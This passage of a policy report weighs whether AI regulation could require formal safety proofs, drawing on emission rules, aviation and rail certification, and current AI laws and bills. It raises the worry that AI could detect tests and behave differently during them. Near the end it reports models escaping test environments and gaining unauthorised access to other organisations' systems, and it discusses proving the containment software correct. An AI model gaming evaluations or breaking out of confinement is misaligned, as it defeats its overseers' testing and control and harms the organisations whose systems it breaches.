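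A regulator could reduce the problem by exempting systems that pose little danger. In the policy essay, Amodei proposes mandatory testing only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. This would spare most small companies, but not a newcomer trying to build one of the most powerful models. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism, since officials who can block a product can use that power to help its competitors.

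Free tools would help newcomers too, which is one reason for ARIA to publish its work openly. But each company would still have to pay to work out what its own system should do and to persuade someone that the proof matched it.

### What car-emission limits show about forcing technology

Governments have sometimes set a standard before an industry was ready to meet it. In 1970 the US Congress required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by about 90% by the 1975 model year. The companies protested that they did not have enough time. The authorities repeatedly postponed the full limits, which took effect only around 1980. But the interim limits were strict enough that manufacturers put catalytic converters in most new American cars from 1975.

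This rule had three advantages over a general rule requiring proof for AI. Officials could measure the pollution from a car's exhaust. The limits covered imports, so a manufacturer could not escape them by building cars abroad. And engineers already knew how a catalytic converter worked, though they had not yet put one in millions of cars.

California had less success with its 1990 requirement that 2% of the cars sold by large manufacturers in 1998 produce no exhaust emissions. Batteries were still too expensive and limited, and in 1996 the state dropped the 1998 target. If companies expect a government to back down, they may invest less in meeting its deadline.

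A requirement to prove that a train's AI never exceeds its movement limit would resemble the 1970 rule, because engineers can state the property and already know how to build a proved monitor. A requirement to prove a general-purpose model harmless would be more like the California target, with the added problem that nobody has a precise definition of a harmless model, whereas everyone could agree on whether a car had zero exhaust emissions.

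Emission limits also show a danger of relying on tests. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Dalrymple and colleagues fear similar behavior from advanced AI. Analyzing the cars' software might have exposed the trick, though inspectors would have needed access to the code.

### What governments now ask of AI developers

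Governments mostly ask AI developers for tests, risk assessments and reports, not formal proof:

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Main evidence | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Law | Model evaluations, risk assessments, incident reports | No routine approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Californian, New York and Illinois laws | Law | Safety frameworks and incident reports | No routine approval |
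| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and outside audits | Company decides |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Checks by independent organisations | Government must approve |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Checks by independent organisations | Government can block |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Tests by government evaluators | Government can block |

The European Union's AI Act most resembles ordinary product certification in its provisions for high-risk systems, such as AI that controls safety components. When those provisions apply, providers will have to have a system assessed against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, though in many cases they can do the assessment themselves. The requirements include accuracy and robustness, so a provider could offer a proof as part of the evidence, but the Act does not require one.

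The Act requires evaluations of the most powerful general-purpose models, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three US state laws as focusing on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Six American companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. It has four layers of protection: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord created no new legal requirements, but President Trump called it morally binding and argued that AI companies should police themselves.

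Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to form safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to put minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They have no deadline for completing an audit. A rail supplier can also appoint its own assessor, but an authority or operator can use the assessor's report to keep a train out of service, whereas the accord gives nobody outside the company that kind of power.

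In the policy essay, Amodei proposes that outside experts test powerful models and that the government be able to block unsafe ones, as the FAA can block an aircraft. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The November essay sets out five principles for legislation, none of which requires proof: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a controlled pace of development for the most advanced models.

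The three bills in Congress would give the government more power than the accord does. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. But as Hashim and colleagues describe the bills, none requires proof. Their prospects are uncertain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects Democrats to be more willing to regulate when they take control of Congress in January, but the White House may resist. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

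Even if one of these proposals became law, it might create little demand for proof. For example, an evaluator might test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The developer could not replace this test with a proof unless it could specify every kind of help that mattered. DO-178C created demand for proof partly because many of its expensive tests checked software against written requirements, so engineers could replace those tests with proofs that the software met the requirements.

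### How closely AI resembles aircraft and trains

Several conditions helped make proof worthwhile in aviation and rail. Some apply to AI that does one job in a regulated machine, but few apply to the most powerful general-purpose models:

| Condition | AI with one regulated job | Powerful general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Usually | Not routinely, though bills would change this |
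| Buyer responsible for accidents | Often | Less often, because harm may fall on strangers |
| Clearly limited function | Often, except for perception | No |
| Slow changes to the product | The machine changes slowly, but the AI may not | No |
| Mature proof tools | For monitors and some small networks | For the software around the model |
| Expensive alternative to proof | Yes, for very low failure rates | Depends on what the rule requires |

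In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, Hunt (2020) studies what AI developers can learn from aviation and identifies two of the main differences between the fields: AI changes faster, and how it works is harder to understand than with ordinary software. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, highlights Hunt's suggestion of a gradual approach that begins with less critical uses. That would give regulators experience before a mistake could kill many people, but proof saves the least money in less critical uses, because the rules require less testing.

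AI developers can also test more cheaply than aircraft manufacturers. A target of one failure in 100,000 hours requires 460,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 10,000 copies running in simulation could complete in 46 hours. A million copies could meet the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours in about six months. If a regulator accepted these simulations, developers would have little reason to pay for proof.

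The calculation is valid only if the simulated situations resemble the real ones. A grid operator might have years of data on normal demand but very little on a cyberattack during a storm. If a regulator required evidence for such rare cases, proof could become the cheaper option again, at least for properties engineers could specify.

Dalrymple and colleagues see a similarity between the SILs used for trains and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which call for stricter precautions as models become more capable. But a SIL applies to one safety function, so an engineer who knows that a brake controller is SIL 4 can write down what it must do. An AI Safety Level applies to a whole model, and engineers who know that a model is dangerous enough for a high level still don't have a specification to verify it against.

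### Where a proof requirement could work

The best candidates are therefore regulated uses of AI with a clear safety property and a buyer who cannot easily avoid the rule. For example, a regulator could set a strict safety requirement for grid controllers and accept a proof of the monitor as one way to meet part of it. Developers could instead use a cheaper method that provided equally good evidence. This would avoid one weakness of Britain's Defence Standard 00-55, which specified the method of proof for suppliers that could sell elsewhere.

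The regulator would also have to make sure that developers could not easily avoid proof by testing instead. RATP had more trouble getting proof from its suppliers once EN 50128 let them rely on testing. An AI rule that accepted a few demonstrations as equivalent to proof would probably have the same result.

A strict requirement to prove safe behaviour before release would in effect ban the most powerful general-purpose models, because nobody can yet write a complete specification of safe behaviour. Tegmark would accept a ban on AGI that lacks quantitative safety limits. The chance to sell the first system that meets the rule might attract investment, but verified AI could not compete until someone built such a system.

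A narrower rule could require proof for the software that confines such a model. Under the White House accord, companies are already expected to ensure that their models do not break into other systems. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI have also reported models going beyond their test environments.

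Suppose a test environment should connect only to three approved computers. That requirement is narrow enough for engineers to prove that the software controlling the connections rejects every other address, whatever the model does. The proof would not show that the model itself was safe, and it would not help if the approved list included the wrong computer or if one of the three could pass messages to the internet. An auditor could check the list and the three computers separately, and the companies have already promised to hire auditors.
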